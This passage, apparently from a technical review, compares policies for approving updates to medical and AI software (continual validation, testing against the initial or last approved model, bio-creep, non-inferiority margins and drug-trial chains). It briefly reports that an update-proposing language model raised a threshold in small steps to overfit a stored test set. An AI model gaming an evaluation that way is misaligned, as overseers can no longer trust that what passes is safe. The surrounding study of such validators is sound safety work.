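Continual validation treats each update as a new version that has to show its safety before deployment:

1. The validator freezes the proposed version, including its language model, instructions, code and thresholds.
2. It assembles scenarios in which the correct answer is no. One drug scenario has 36 volunteers, a 10% dropout rate and a true difference exactly at the limit of what regulators allow. If the update uses a kind of information that the existing scenarios do not vary, the validator adds new ones.
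3. It generates new data for every scenario, 500,000 simulated studies in each.
4. It runs the proposed version and a fixed reference analysis on the same data, then counts the false positives that the update adds and removes.
5. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the update's false-positive rate in each scenario. It does this directly from the update's own errors and also by adding the difference between the two analyses to a known bound for the reference, and uses the lower result.
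6. It deploys the update only if the bound is at most 0.0452 in every scenario. Otherwise the current version stays in use, and the language model receives the result before making its next proposal.

The confidence requirement becomes stricter with every attempt. Sun and colleagues allow a total probability of 0.5% that the process ever deploys a version whose false-positive rate exceeds 0.0452 in a tested scenario. They reserve a fifth of this for errors in validating the reference analysis and divide the rest among the updates, giving update r a share of

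δᵣ = 6 × 0.004 / (π²r²)

The first update gets about 0.24%, and the tenth gets about 0.0024%. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares never total more than 0.4%, however many updates the language model proposes. The limit of 0.0452 is below 0.05 to leave room for the small chance that a bad version passes.

New data matter because the language model learns from earlier results and could overfit a stored test set. In several runs with the product analyst, the language model raised a threshold in small steps towards the reported limit. In the drug study, the static benchmark also missed the harmful updates that affected only drugs near the cut-off for the wider limits, because its stored scenarios did not include those drugs.

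A refusal can also lead to a better proposal. In one run, the language model proposed checking the product experiment daily, and the validator refused because the bound on the false-positive rate was 0.170. The model eventually proposed allowing an early launch only on extremely strong evidence, with a more ordinary threshold on the last day. That version passed, and after a further adjustment the final version had a false-positive rate of 0.043.

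Across all runs, continual validation deployed 117 of 198 updates to the drug analyst and 170 of 200 to the product analyst. Its power was 82% of that achieved by an ideal policy that knew each version's true error rate and power in the drug study, and 96% in the product study.

### All three approaches on one sequence of updates

An earlier, smaller experiment in the same paper allows a more direct comparison with fixed approval. Claude Sonnet 5 proposed eight updates to a drug analyst that started out very cautious. The first version, which fixed approval would have kept permanently, referred 64% of the studies to a human and recognised only 26% of the equivalent drugs on its own.

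An early form of continual validation approved five of the eight updates. The share of studies referred to a human fell to 12%, and the analyst recognised 57% of the equivalent drugs. No deployed version had a false-positive rate above 0.043. Approving every update would have raised the rate to a peak of 0.066 and kept it above 0.05 for five consecutive versions. It would have fallen again only because the eighth update happened to replace a harmful rule from the third.

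The validator also rejected one safe update. The update's true false-positive rate was about 0.045, but the upper bound was 0.0501, just above that experiment's limit of 0.05. The language model then proposed a milder version of the same change, which passed.

Continual validation's guarantee covers only the situations that the validator simulates. Sun and colleagues also tried the deployed drug analysts on 690 other scenarios, and the false-positive rate reached 0.058 in a few where volunteers' measurements affected whether they dropped out. The method also needs a large, readily available supply of cases with known answers. Each validation of the drug analyst used about 447 million simulated studies and took around 18 minutes on one graphics processor. A developer of stroke software who could not simulate brain scans realistically would have to wait for cases from real patients.

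## Testing every update against the initial model

Initial-model testing compares every candidate with the first approved model, no matter how many versions have followed it. The developer must keep running the first model in the background on new patients. A candidate passes if the monitoring data show that it is an acceptable update to the first model. If several candidates pass at once, hospitals get the newest.

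This policy tests every update against the first model, so small losses can't add up over many updates and take the product below that model's level. The policy therefore works well when updates tend to get steadily worse. But the minimum standard stays at the first model's level even after the product has become much better.

Suppose the margin is 0.05 on both endpoints and the developer proposes a new version of a product that has already improved:

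| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model in use | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Proposed update | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Compared with the initial model, the proposal gains 1 point of sensitivity and loses 4 points of specificity, so it is acceptable. Compared with the model in use, it loses 9 points of sensitivity and 14 of specificity. In the stroke software's hospital network, that would mean about 20 more missed blockages and 508 more false alarms a year.

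Approving this proposal is a bad approval because the proposal is not an acceptable update to the model in use. The approval is not a statistical error, though, because the proposal meets the policy's standard and the policy would always approve it with unlimited data.

The possible loss grows as the product improves, because on a single endpoint an acceptable update can fall to ε below the initial model. In this example, the score could drop from 0.80 to 0.65. If the initial model had scored 0.97, the largest possible drop would be eight points, from a perfect 1.00 to 0.92. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that the policy can be useful when the initial model is already very accurate.

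The test also becomes easier to pass as candidates improve on the initial model. With one endpoint, a test level of 0.05 and a standard error of two percentage points for the comparison, a candidate that is one point better than the initial model will show a significant gain only 13% of the time, while one that is ten points better will almost always do so. This helps to explain why initial-model testing led to about 21 updates in the retraining simulation, while last-approved testing led to only three or four. But a candidate that is worse than the model in use can also pass. If the model in use is ten points better than the initial model, a candidate that is only five points better than the initial model will still show a significant gain over it 80% of the time.

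### The placebo argument

A manufacturer might defend the policy, Feng and colleagues note, on the grounds that current law only requires a model to perform better than placebo. For software, "placebo" means the usual care without the program. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A new drug only has to beat placebo. It does not have to beat the best drug available.
2. The initial model met the equivalent standard for software, so it was good enough.
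3. Any version as good as the initial model is also good enough.
4. An update should therefore only have to pass a test against the initial model.

The claim about drugs is roughly right, although researchers often compare a new drug with an existing treatment when leaving patients untreated would be unethical. It is less clear that the rule for drugs applies to software, which the FDA regulates as a medical device. *AEGIS* explains that under the agency's 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer shows that a new device is as safe and effective as a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The manufacturer therefore compares its device with another product, not with a placebo. The procedure could still help the manufacturer's case, since the initial model might serve as a kind of predicate for later versions. *AEGIS* draws this parallel for its own fixed reference.

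A more important difference between the two cases is that a software update normally replaces the previous version. When a regulator approves a mediocre new drug, doctors can still prescribe the better drugs already on the market. Beating placebo may be a reasonable condition for selling a product, but an approval policy for updates is used to decide whether one version should replace another. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, a paper on the ethics of medical software that keeps learning, makes the related point that regulators designed their existing approaches for products that don't evolve, such as drugs.

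Even if the initial model was good enough, a version that passes may not be, because it can be up to ε worse on an endpoint. Suppose doctors working without the software catch 67% of cases and the initial model catches 70%. An update that catches 66% can pass if its specificity has improved, although it catches fewer cases than the doctors alone. To prevent this, the designer would have to set each margin smaller than the initial model's advantage over usual care.

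The hardest question is whether users who now have a better model are owed only the old standard. The manufacturer can argue that hospitals agreed to a sensitivity of 0.70 and that anything above this was a bonus. A company that never updated its product would have left them at 0.70 without breaking any rule, so it would be odd if releasing an improvement created a new duty. A rule that made every gain permanent might also discourage companies from releasing improvements, in case they later wanted to go back.

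These points have some force, but they compare the update with the initial model, when hospitals are already using a better one. In the stroke software's hospital network, the model in use would miss 44 of the year's 220 blockages, the proposed update about 64 and the initial model 66. Replacing the model in use with the update would therefore mean about 20 more missed blockages a year, even though the update would miss about two fewer than the initial model.

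A less accurate version may be worth accepting, for instance if the better one depends on an expensive measurement. The company could then ask hospitals or the regulator to agree to that particular loss of accuracy, so it doesn't need a policy that approves such losses automatically. The placebo argument may therefore justify letting a company sell the weaker version as a separate product, but it doesn't justify replacing a better version with it.

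### Repeated testing

Initial-model testing uses the same significance level for every candidate, however many the developer has already submitted, so the risk of at least one false approval builds up. At a 5% level, that risk reaches 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, after 20 independent tests of candidates just short of acceptable.

The expected number of false approvals is 20 × 0.05, or one. Candidates that are far below the standard would pass less often.

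In practice, the tests would not be fully independent, because they all use the same reference model and candidates waiting at the same time share some patients. This dependence changes the probability of at least one false approval but not the expected number, which is still one. To keep that probability below 5% over 20 tests, the designer could set each test's significance level at 0.0025. An estimated gain would then have to be about 2.8 standard errors to count as significant, up from about 1.6, so the policy would reject more real improvements.

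A false approval has limited consequences under this policy. Hospitals use the unacceptable model until the policy approves another, but the next candidate is still tested against the initial model, so the mistake doesn't make it easier for another unacceptable model to pass.

Stricter tests or more data would reduce these errors, but neither would solve the problem with the proposal at (0.71, 0.66), because that proposal meets the policy's standard.

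### Proposals that improve, decline and recover

Feng and colleagues also ran the testing policies in the simulation where proposals improve for 15 time points and then alternate between decline and recovery, changing direction every ten. They consider this more realistic than a developer who submits only worse models. The simulation lasts 100 time points, with 200 new cases at each, and a candidate can wait for at most five time points, so the final decision on it rests on no more than about 1,000 cases.

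These are the averages for the four simple policies, with specificity before sensitivity:

| Policy | Models approved, including the first | Bad approvals in the worst window | Cumulative utility | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind approval | 99.00 | 15.00 | 0.762 / 0.762 | 0.712 / 0.711 |
| Initial-model testing | 43.36 | 6.30 | 0.765 / 0.766 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| Last-approved testing | 3.74 | 0.02 | 0.790 / 0.791 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
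| Fixed approval | 1.00 | 0 | 0.697 / 0.697 | 0.697 / 0.697 |

Initial-model testing rejected more than half of the updates, yet its cumulative utility was less than half a point higher than blind approval's. During the first 15 time points, the product became much better than the initial model. When the proposed updates began to worsen, many were still clearly better than the initial model, so the policy approved them and the product declined.

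A version can count as a bad approval even while the proposals are recovering, because it may still be worse than an earlier approved model. For example, a version at 0.76 on both endpoints is a bad approval if an earlier approved model reached 0.80 on both.

Testing against the last approved model led to fewer than three updates on average, but by the end of the simulation it was about five points ahead of testing against the initial model on both endpoints. Once a good version was approved, it became the reference, and the weaker proposals that followed were tested against it. Testing against the initial model ended with only half as much improvement over that model.

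The final column also suggests that initial-model testing stops approving declining models once their advantage over the initial model is too small to detect. Blind approval's final score shows that the last proposals were at about 0.71, only a point and a half better than the initial model. A test with at most 1,000 cases would often miss such a small gain, which is probably why initial-model testing kept somewhat better versions and ended at 0.749. If so, more monitoring data would have made its result worse, because a more powerful test would detect that the declining models were still slightly better than the initial one, and the policy would approve them.

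In the preprint's table, initial-model testing had the most bad approvals and the lowest utility of the policies that run a test, including the two that test against every earlier approved model. Blind approval, which runs no test, had more than twice as many bad approvals and slightly lower utility, and fixed approval had by far the lowest utility. The paper's statement that initial-model testing had "the worst error and cumulative utility" in this simulation, which is repeated in the journal version, is therefore correct only for the policies that run a test.

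### A fixed reference for sepsis software

The *AEGIS* proposal, published in October 2026, includes a trial of a fixed reference with software that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care patients. The researchers used records from 20,336 patients at one hospital and set aside 4,067 as a permanent test set. They trained a first model on 8,134 of the others, then retrained it ten times as they added new batches of data. To provoke different decisions, they included deliberately distorted records and patients from a second hospital in batches six to ten. They intended the trial to be a demonstration of the decision rules, not a clinical evaluation.

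The first model had a sensitivity of 0.723, which became the fixed reference. *AEGIS* evaluates each new model in this order:

1. It rejects the model if sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. It sends the model to clinicians for review if sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the fixed reference.
3. It approves the model with extra monitoring if the new patients' measurements differ moderately from earlier ones, or if there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
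4. Otherwise, it approves the model.

A separate alarm warns that the model already in use may be unsafe, for example because the incoming data have changed drastically. The table shows the first model and the last six.

| Round | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 0.933 | Approved |
| 5 | 0.753 | 0.929 | Approved |
| 6 | 0.809 | 0.881 | Approved with extra monitoring |
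| 7 | 0.702 | 0.950 | Sent for clinical review |
| 8 | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approved, with an alarm |
| 9 | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approved |
| 10 | 0.428 | 0.999 | Rejected, with an alarm |

The decisions in rounds 7 and 8 look inconsistent. With a tolerance of 0.015, the lowest sensitivity that avoids review is 0.708. The round 7 model was 0.021 below the reference and went to review, but *AEGIS* approved the round 8 model, which was 0.026 below the reference.

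The explanation is in the methods section, where the researchers describe removing parts of the system to see which decisions change. The full version combines the alarm with a "gold-standard deferral", and they also use "gold-standard" for the comparison with the fixed reference. Without the alarm and the deferral, the model in round 8 would have gone to review. So the system appears to set aside the comparison with the fixed reference when the alarm sounds.

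Another of the researchers' checks supports this reading. They varied the tolerance from zero to 0.05, and tightening it did not change the decision in round 8. If the comparison had still applied, a tolerance of zero would have sent a model with a sensitivity of 0.697 to review. The minimum sensitivity of 0.65 evidently still applies during an alarm, since the model in round 10 was rejected.

The main text does not define the deferral, and the published decision rule has no exception for it. The article also describes the alarm and the approval decision as independent, which is hard to reconcile with an alarm that switches off one of the approval checks. It justifies approving a new model during an alarm on the grounds that a risk to the model in use strengthens the case for replacing it. That makes sense if the new model performs better on the changed data, but its score of 0.697 is no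 evidence of this, because the permanent test set contained none of the distorted records that set off the alarm.

The differences between these models are also small compared with the noise. About 9% of the patients in the first training set had sepsis. If the test set had a similar share, it contained about 360 cases, and the gap between 0.702 and 0.697 is roughly two patients. *AEGIS* compared the scores directly in this trial, without a non-inferiority test. When the researchers redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times, round 7 led to the same decision in only 59% of the draws.

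Even without the deferral, the fixed reference would have left later gains exposed. By round 5, *AEGIS* had approved a model with a sensitivity of 0.753, but a replacement at 0.708 would still have avoided review. Under the standard that Feng and colleagues use, with a margin of five points, the model in round 8 is an acceptable update to the first model: it loses 2.6 points of sensitivity and gains 2.3 of specificity. It is not an acceptable update to the model from round 5, because it loses 5.6 points of sensitivity. (Much of this loss may come from a change in the alert threshold, since the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the threshold, barely moved.)

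The same article's trial on brain tumours shows the problem more clearly. The models outline tumours on MRI scans, and the score, from 0 to 1, measures how much each outline overlaps with an expert's. The first approved model scored 0.690, and the best, in round 7, scored 0.742. The researchers then kept adding scans taken before surgery, although the test set contained only scans taken after treatment. The next five models scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698.

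All five scored higher than the first approved model, so a policy that tested them only against that model would have approved them all. *AEGIS* rejected all five because, in this trial, it also required each candidate to beat the most recently approved model.

That requirement allowed no loss, and the researchers examined the effect of relaxing it. With a tolerance of 0.019, the model at 0.723 would just pass against the one at 0.742 and become the new reference. The model at 0.714 would then pass against 0.723, and so on down to 0.698. If the reference had stayed at 0.742, the same tolerance would have let through only the first of the five models.

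## Testing every update against the last approved model

In last-approved testing, the developer compares each candidate with the model hospitals are using now. If the candidate is approved, it becomes the reference for the next one. The developer only has to run two models side by side, however many versions came before.

Testing every update against the last approved model looks like the natural policy because a hospital would want to know whether the new version is better than the one it has. The policy also protects earlier gains. Feng and colleagues note that it encourages a model to improve over time, and it had the highest utility in their simulation where the performance of proposed updates rises and falls.

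But the reference can also go down. Each time the policy approves a slightly worse version, the next candidate faces a slightly lower standard.

### How correct approvals add up to a decline

Suppose the tests never make a mistake, so the policy approves a candidate exactly when it is an acceptable update to the model in use. The developer's first update loses the full margin ε on sensitivity and gains a tiny amount η on specificity. The next update does the reverse, and the developer keeps alternating. After n replacements, each endpoint has lost ε half the time and gained η half the time, so the loss on each endpoint is

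n(ε − η) / 2

As η shrinks, the possible loss on each endpoint after n replacements approaches nε/2, where ε is the margin. With a margin of 0.05, 20 replacements can lower each endpoint by almost 0.5. A model that started at 0.90 on both would end at about 0.40, worse than tossing a coin, even though every approval was correct by the policy's standard.

No developer can lower both endpoints equally by more than this, because every update has to improve at least one endpoint, so the sum of the two falls by less than ε each time. But a developer can lower one endpoint much further by choosing the same one every time. A sensitivity of 0.87 would then fall to 0.02 after 17 replacements, while specificity rose slightly.

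Adding endpoints loosens the limit. With K endpoints, an update can lower all but one of them, so the average loss per endpoint can approach nε(K − 1)/K. If a designer measures sensitivity and specificity separately in two age groups, 20 replacements could lower each of the four endpoints by almost 0.75. Separate endpoints for subgroups make it harder for each update to pass, but they don't stop the losses from adding up.

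### False approvals

Real tests also make mistakes, and the false approvals that build up over many tests are a separate cause of decline from bio-creep.

Losses from updates approved by chance can differ greatly in size from losses that the margin allows. Suppose the margin is five points and a developer submits 20 candidates that each lose slightly more than that on one endpoint. At a test level of 0.05, about one of them will pass by chance, lowering that endpoint by roughly five points. If the 20 candidates each lose slightly less than the margin and gain a little elsewhere, all of them will pass once there is enough data, and the total loss can approach 50 points on both endpoints.

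A false approval also does more lasting harm here than under initial-model testing, because the unacceptable model becomes the reference, and later candidates only have to match it.

### How an honest developer gets there

A developer does not have to be trying to exploit the policy. Suppose the maker of some stroke software makes four changes to simplify it or cut its cost, with a margin of five points:

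| Version | Reason for the change | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Smaller model that runs on cheaper hardware | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 3 | No longer needs details from patient records | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 4 | Fewer image features, so it is easier to explain | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 5 | Works with faster, lower-quality scans | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Each change has a sensible purpose and is acceptable compared with the previous version. Together, the changes lower both endpoints by six points, and nobody ever decided to accept that loss in exchange for cheaper software.

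Requiring improvement on one endpoint offers little protection, because a developer can usually meet the requirement by moving the alert threshold. A model that overfits its training data may be slightly worse overall, but with a lower threshold it will still catch more true cases than the old model. The alternation between endpoints could also arise without the developer intending it. If an update misses more blockages, hospitals complain, and the developer lowers the threshold in the next version. If that version causes too many false alarms, the developer raises the threshold again. When each new model is also a little worse than the last, both endpoints decline.

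### A simulation of steady deterioration

Feng and colleagues tested the policies on a developer whose proposals follow this alternating pattern. As in the earlier chain, each proposal is 2.5 points worse than the model in use on one endpoint and 1.25 points better on the other.

The simulation lasts 200 time points, and a candidate can wait for at most five. The first time point brings 200 new labelled cases, and each later one brings ten more than the one before, so the last brings 2,190. These are the averages over 50 runs for every simple policy except blind approval, with specificity before sensitivity:

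| Policy | Models approved, including the first | Bad approvals in the worst window | Cumulative utility | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-approved testing | 9.86 | 1.18 | 0.763 / 0.761 | 0.719 / 0.715 |
| Initial-model testing | 2.22 | 0.06 | 0.781 / 0.781 | 0.778 / 0.779 |
| Fixed approval | 1.00 | 0 | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.787 / 0.788 |

Testing against the last approved model led to about nine replacements and a loss of about seven points on each endpoint. In the stroke software's hospital network, that loss would mean about 16 more missed blockages and 247 more false alarms a year. Every proposal was an acceptable update to the model it would replace, so the loss did not come from test errors. But all replacements after the first were bad approvals, because they were not acceptable compared with the initial model.

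The loss is somewhat larger than the step sizes imply. Each replacement lowers the sum of the two endpoints by 1.25 points, so 8.86 replacements should lower each endpoint by an average of about 5.5 points, but the table shows a loss of about seven. Feng and colleagues do not comment on the difference.

The decline seems to have sped up. At a constant rate, the average loss over the whole simulation would have been about half the final loss, but it was only a little over a third. The growing supply of data probably explains this. A proposal passes only if the test detects its gain of 1.25 points and also confirms that its loss of 2.5 points is within the margin. If the standard error of each comparison is two points, the proposal passes only about 5% of the time. With 16 times as many cases, the standard error falls to half a point and the proposal passes about 80% of the time. Collecting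 more monitoring data therefore speeds up this kind of decline, even though it normally makes a test safer.

Initial-model testing did much better. It usually approved one early proposal, which really was acceptable compared with the initial model. After that, the developer's proposals were no longer better than the initial model on either endpoint, so they could pass only by chance. Fixed approval did best because every available change made the product worse.

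### Keeping any update that scores higher

Many developers use a weaker version of this policy. They replace the current model whenever a new one scores higher on validation data, which are labelled cases held back from training. They don't run a hypothesis test, so a gain of a tenth of a point is enough.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this rule accepts false improvements, meaning updates that do no better than the current model on a separate set of cases not used to choose them. Across five datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were false improvements. The share was highest for small gains, at 38% to 64% when the validation gain was half a point or less. It was at most 4% for gains above two points, and none of the 726 updates that gained more than five points was a false improvement.

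Part of the problem is ordinary noise, but choosing among many candidates makes it worse. Write Δ̂(c) for the measured gain of candidate c over the current model. A developer who picks the candidate with the highest score also tends to pick one that was lucky on the validation data, so that

E[ max Δ̂(c) ] ≥ max E[ Δ̂(c) ]

The left side is the winner's expected score, and the right side is the largest true gain available. Suppose a developer tries 173 versions, none better than the current model, and measures each with an independent chance error of about one point. The highest-scoring one will appear about 2.7 points better than the current model.

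Sunaryono used 173 candidates for yes-or-no tasks, but they were closely related combinations of the same few models, so their errors largely overlapped. In the 11 new datasets, the average exaggeration was about a third of a point, which hardly matters for a five-point gain but would account for most of a half-point gain.

The gate that Sunaryono proposes instead works like this:

1. It divides 1,800 labelled cases into three groups of 600.
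2. It chooses the best candidate on two groups and compares it with the current model on the third. It repeats this until each group has served once for the comparison.
3. It combines the three comparisons and resamples the results 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain could vary by chance.
4. It accepts the update only if the fifth percentile of the resampled gains is above half a point.

If an update passes the gate, the final version is chosen again using all 1,800 cases. The half-point is a minimum gain, unlike a non-inferiority margin, which is a permitted loss. The table shows the share of accepted updates that were false improvements.

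| Data | Any higher score | Proposed gate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 further public datasets | 25.6% | 1.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from requiring stronger evidence. On the 11 new datasets, the resampling bound alone cut the rate of false improvements from 19.1% to 7.0%, and adding the half-point minimum cut it to 2.7%. Using separate data for choosing and judging lowered it to 1.1%, but that last drop was not statistically significant. The separation had a larger effect on the 14 further datasets, reducing the rate from 3.4% to 1.2% among the yes-or-no tasks.

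The gate also rejects many good updates. For every 100 decisions on the 11 new datasets, the simple rule accepted 59.5 updates that really gained more than half a point, and the gate accepted 24.9. The gate's updates gained 2.5 times as much on average, but it accepted only about a quarter as many, so it delivered about two thirds of the simple rule's total improvement. A developer who cares only about average performance might prefer the simple rule, at least for a single update.

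Sunaryono did not test chains of updates, so these figures don't show how far a product would decline over many rounds. *PACE* comes closer to testing this. In its experiments, a language model suggested one change per round to the instructions of a small AI agent, and the agent kept any change that raised its score on the same 40 problems. In the runs where no large improvement was available, the agent kept 13 to 21 changes, and 72% to 100% of them brought no real gain. The worst result was a serious decline, with the most fragile agent losing 4.9 points of accuracy.

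### A smaller margin

Shrinking the margin limits bio-creep, since the largest possible loss is proportional to the margin. But halving the margin requires about four times as much data, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of cases.

| Margin | Largest loss per endpoint after 20 replacements | Labelled cases needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
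| 0.025 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 25 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 100 |

Even the smallest margin here only slows the decline. A developer who makes 200 replacements could still lower each endpoint by 50 points. The designer could cap the total loss by shrinking the margin with every replacement, in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. But the tenth update would then have a margin a hundredth the size of the first and need about 10,000 times as many cases.

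Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, describes a procedure that needs fewer labels. It runs both models on all incoming cases and requests labels for only some of the cases where they disagree. When the models give the same answer for a patient, knowing the correct answer would not show which model is more accurate. If the models disagree on a share ρ of cases and the margin is ε, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to (ρ/ε)². Balachandran proves that no procedure can improve on this rate, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, when ρ is at least twice the margin. Halving the margin therefore still quadruples the number of labels, although fewer are needed to begin with. Among updates that needed labels in his experiments, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 for a procedure that labelled every case.

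When the models disagree less often than the margin, the procedure needs no labels, because two versions that differ on 2% of scans, for example, can differ by at most two points in overall accuracy. Sensitivity can fall much further. In the stroke software's hospital network, 2% of the 3,851 patients is 77 people. If all 77 were among the 220 patients with a blockage, the new version could lose 35 points of sensitivity.

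### Requiring superiority

A designer could also set the margin to zero, since correct approvals could then never add up to a decline.

Feng and colleagues warn that a zero margin can be too strict. The definition lets a candidate tie with the reference on one endpoint if it gains on the other, but a test can rarely confirm a tie. Suppose a new version is three points better on sensitivity and exactly equal on specificity, with a standard error of one point for each. With a five-point margin, it would pass about 92% of the time. With no margin, it would also need to show a significant gain in specificity, which could happen only by luck, so it would pass about 5% of the time however much data was collected. A zero margin would also block a cheaper model that was just as accurate as the reference.

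Requiring the candidate to be better is easier when there is a single measure. *PACE* does this with a betting procedure that uses only the problems that exactly one of the two versions gets right. The stake starts at 1, grows by half when the candidate is right and shrinks by half when the current version is right. The candidate goes live if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The candidate needs at least eight wins, and on 40 problems eight wins without a loss are a 20-point improvement, so the procedure can easily miss smaller ones. When the available gain was about 18 points, the procedure gained 14 on average, while accepting every candidate with a higher score gained the full 18.

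A designer with two endpoints could combine them into one measure, but then neither is protected separately. In the clinical tasks, Sunaryono used net benefit, which counted one extra true positive as worth four false positives. None of the 1,199 updates that his gate accepted was a false improvement by that measure. The simple rule's false improvements all came from two families of health surveys, and the difference between the rules was not statistically significant across the six independent data sources. Per 1,000 patients, the accepted updates added about 91 true positives and 197 false positives, raising the number flagged from 98 to 386. Specificity must have fallen by at least 19.7 points on average, about four times the five-point margin that Feng and colleagues use. Whether the extra true positives justify that drop depends on the four-to-one weighting, which the designer has to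 choose in advance.

### A stricter test level

A stricter level reduces false approvals and requires relatively few extra labels. In Balachandran's formulas, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of a false verdict. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0025 roughly doubles the number of labels, whereas making the margin 20 times smaller would multiply it by 400.

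But a stricter test does not stop bio-creep, because the approvals that cause it are correct. For the steady-deterioration proposals, with a standard error of half a point, lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.0025 reduces the chance of passing from about 80% to 37%, which slows the decline. With four times as much data, the chance rises to 99% even at the stricter level. The stricter test also rejects more real improvements than the looser one does with the same amount of data.

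The same limit applies to guarantees that cover a whole series of updates. Balachandran divides a fixed error budget among all future updates, with smaller shares for later ones, so that the probability of ever certifying an update that loses more than the tolerance stays below a chosen level. He says this rules out bio-creep "in the family-wise sense", but the guarantee covers only false certificates, and each correct certificate still allows a loss of up to the tolerance. If the tolerance is one point and 20 updates in a row each lose 0.9 points of accuracy, all 20 certificates can be correct even though the last version is 18 points less accurate than the first.

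## Evidence on gradual decline from drug trials

Feng and colleagues' simulation of steady deterioration was bound to show some decline when updates were tested against the last approved model, because every update the developer proposed was slightly worse overall than the model in use. Drug trials offer some evidence on whether bio-creep also happens when nobody is trying to cause it.

When an effective drug for a serious illness already exists, researchers usually test the next one against it instead of a placebo. A new drug found to be non-inferior can become the comparator for the one after it. Only the first trial in the chain includes a placebo, so small losses in effectiveness could add up until a new drug does nothing, and the last trial might not reveal it.

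### Antifungal drugs and antibiotics

Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, illustrates the danger with antifungal drugs for patients who have a fever and too few infection-fighting white blood cells. The first, amphotericin B deoxycholate, was approved in the 1970s based on trials with fewer than 100 patients. A newer form, liposomal amphotericin B, had the same 49% success rate in a non-inferiority trial. In the next trial, voriconazole succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the liposomal drug. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 to 0.1 percentage points worse for voriconazole.

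An FDA advisory committee concluded in October 2001 that these results were not adequate evidence of efficacy. With a margin of 15 or 20 points, voriconazole would have passed although it was significantly worse, and a fourth drug would then have been compared with a weaker drug. The example shows how a chain could decline, but the committee objected before it went any further. However, *Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole* (Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche, 2006) notes that the published report called voriconazole a suitable alternative, and that later medical articles mostly repeated such conclusions uncritically.

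Fleming blames wide margins for much of the risk of gradual decline. Suppose the existing antibiotic cures 80% of patients, and a trial has 300 patients and a margin of 15 points. A new antibiotic with a true cure rate of 70% would pass 18% of the time, although it would leave 50% more patients uncured. With a margin of 10 points, it would pass 2.5% of the time, but the trial would need 672 patients to have the same chance of approving an equally good drug.

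Fleming also points to ear infections, sinus infections and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. The FDA approved more than a dozen antibiotics for each based on repeated non-inferiority trials, and he argues that some may not help patients at all. His worry is reasonable, but the number of approvals doesn't show whether later antibiotics were worse than earlier ones.

### Simulated chains of drug trials

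In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of 11 trials to find out when bio-creep occurs. The first trial in each chain compared a drug with a placebo, and the other ten compared new drugs with an approved one. They ran 1,000 chains for every setting, with 1,000 patients in each trial.

The simulations measured a drug's effect by its hazard ratio, here the rate of bad outcomes on placebo divided by the rate on the drug. The first drug had a true hazard ratio of 1.5. To win approval, a new drug had to show that it kept at least half of the comparator's effect over placebo. In most of the simulations, an approved drug became the next comparator only if its estimated effect was also higher than the current comparator's. This extra condition makes the chain of comparators safer than last-approved testing, which lacks it.

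In one typical setting, the new drugs had an average hazard ratio of 1.36, somewhat worse than the first drug. After all 11 trials, the median comparator still had a hazard ratio of 1.50, and 90% of the chains ended with one between 1.29 and 1.70. Only 0.6% of the chains ever approved an ineffective drug, defined as one with a hazard ratio of 1.10 or less.

Bio-creep was more common when the new drugs were weaker and when drug effects changed from trial to trial. To model such changes, Everson-Stewart and Emerson assumed that every drug worked in only some patients. The share who benefited either varied at random or fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. The table gives the percentage of chains that approved an ineffective drug when the average new drug had a hazard ratio of about 1.17. The columns show how many bad outcomes each trial recorded before it stopped, which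 determines its precision.

| Drug effects across trials | 100 outcomes per trial | 500 outcomes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Varying at random | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Weakening steadily | 16.3% | 10.2% |

Larger trials nearly eliminated the problem when effects were constant but helped much less when effects weakened. A trial can measure the difference between two drugs very precisely without revealing that both have stopped working.

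The quality of the new drugs relative to the comparator also mattered. In one set of simulations with weakening effects, the average new drug had a hazard ratio of 1.36 throughout the chain, and no chain approved an ineffective drug. When new drugs were instead slightly worse on average than the current comparator, 23.3% of chains approved an ineffective drug and 12.7% approved a harmful one. If the researchers also ignored the uncertainty in the comparator's effect, those figures rose to 44.0% and 28.2%.

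A chance overestimate in the first trial could lead to the approval of an ineffective drug later in the chain. In chains where an ineffective drug was later approved, the first trial typically estimated a hazard ratio of about 1.93 for a drug whose true value was about 1.5. In the other chains, the typical estimate was about 1.74. An overestimate in the first trial makes later drugs look better than they are, because the researchers calculate each drug's effect over placebo by adding up the comparisons along the chain.

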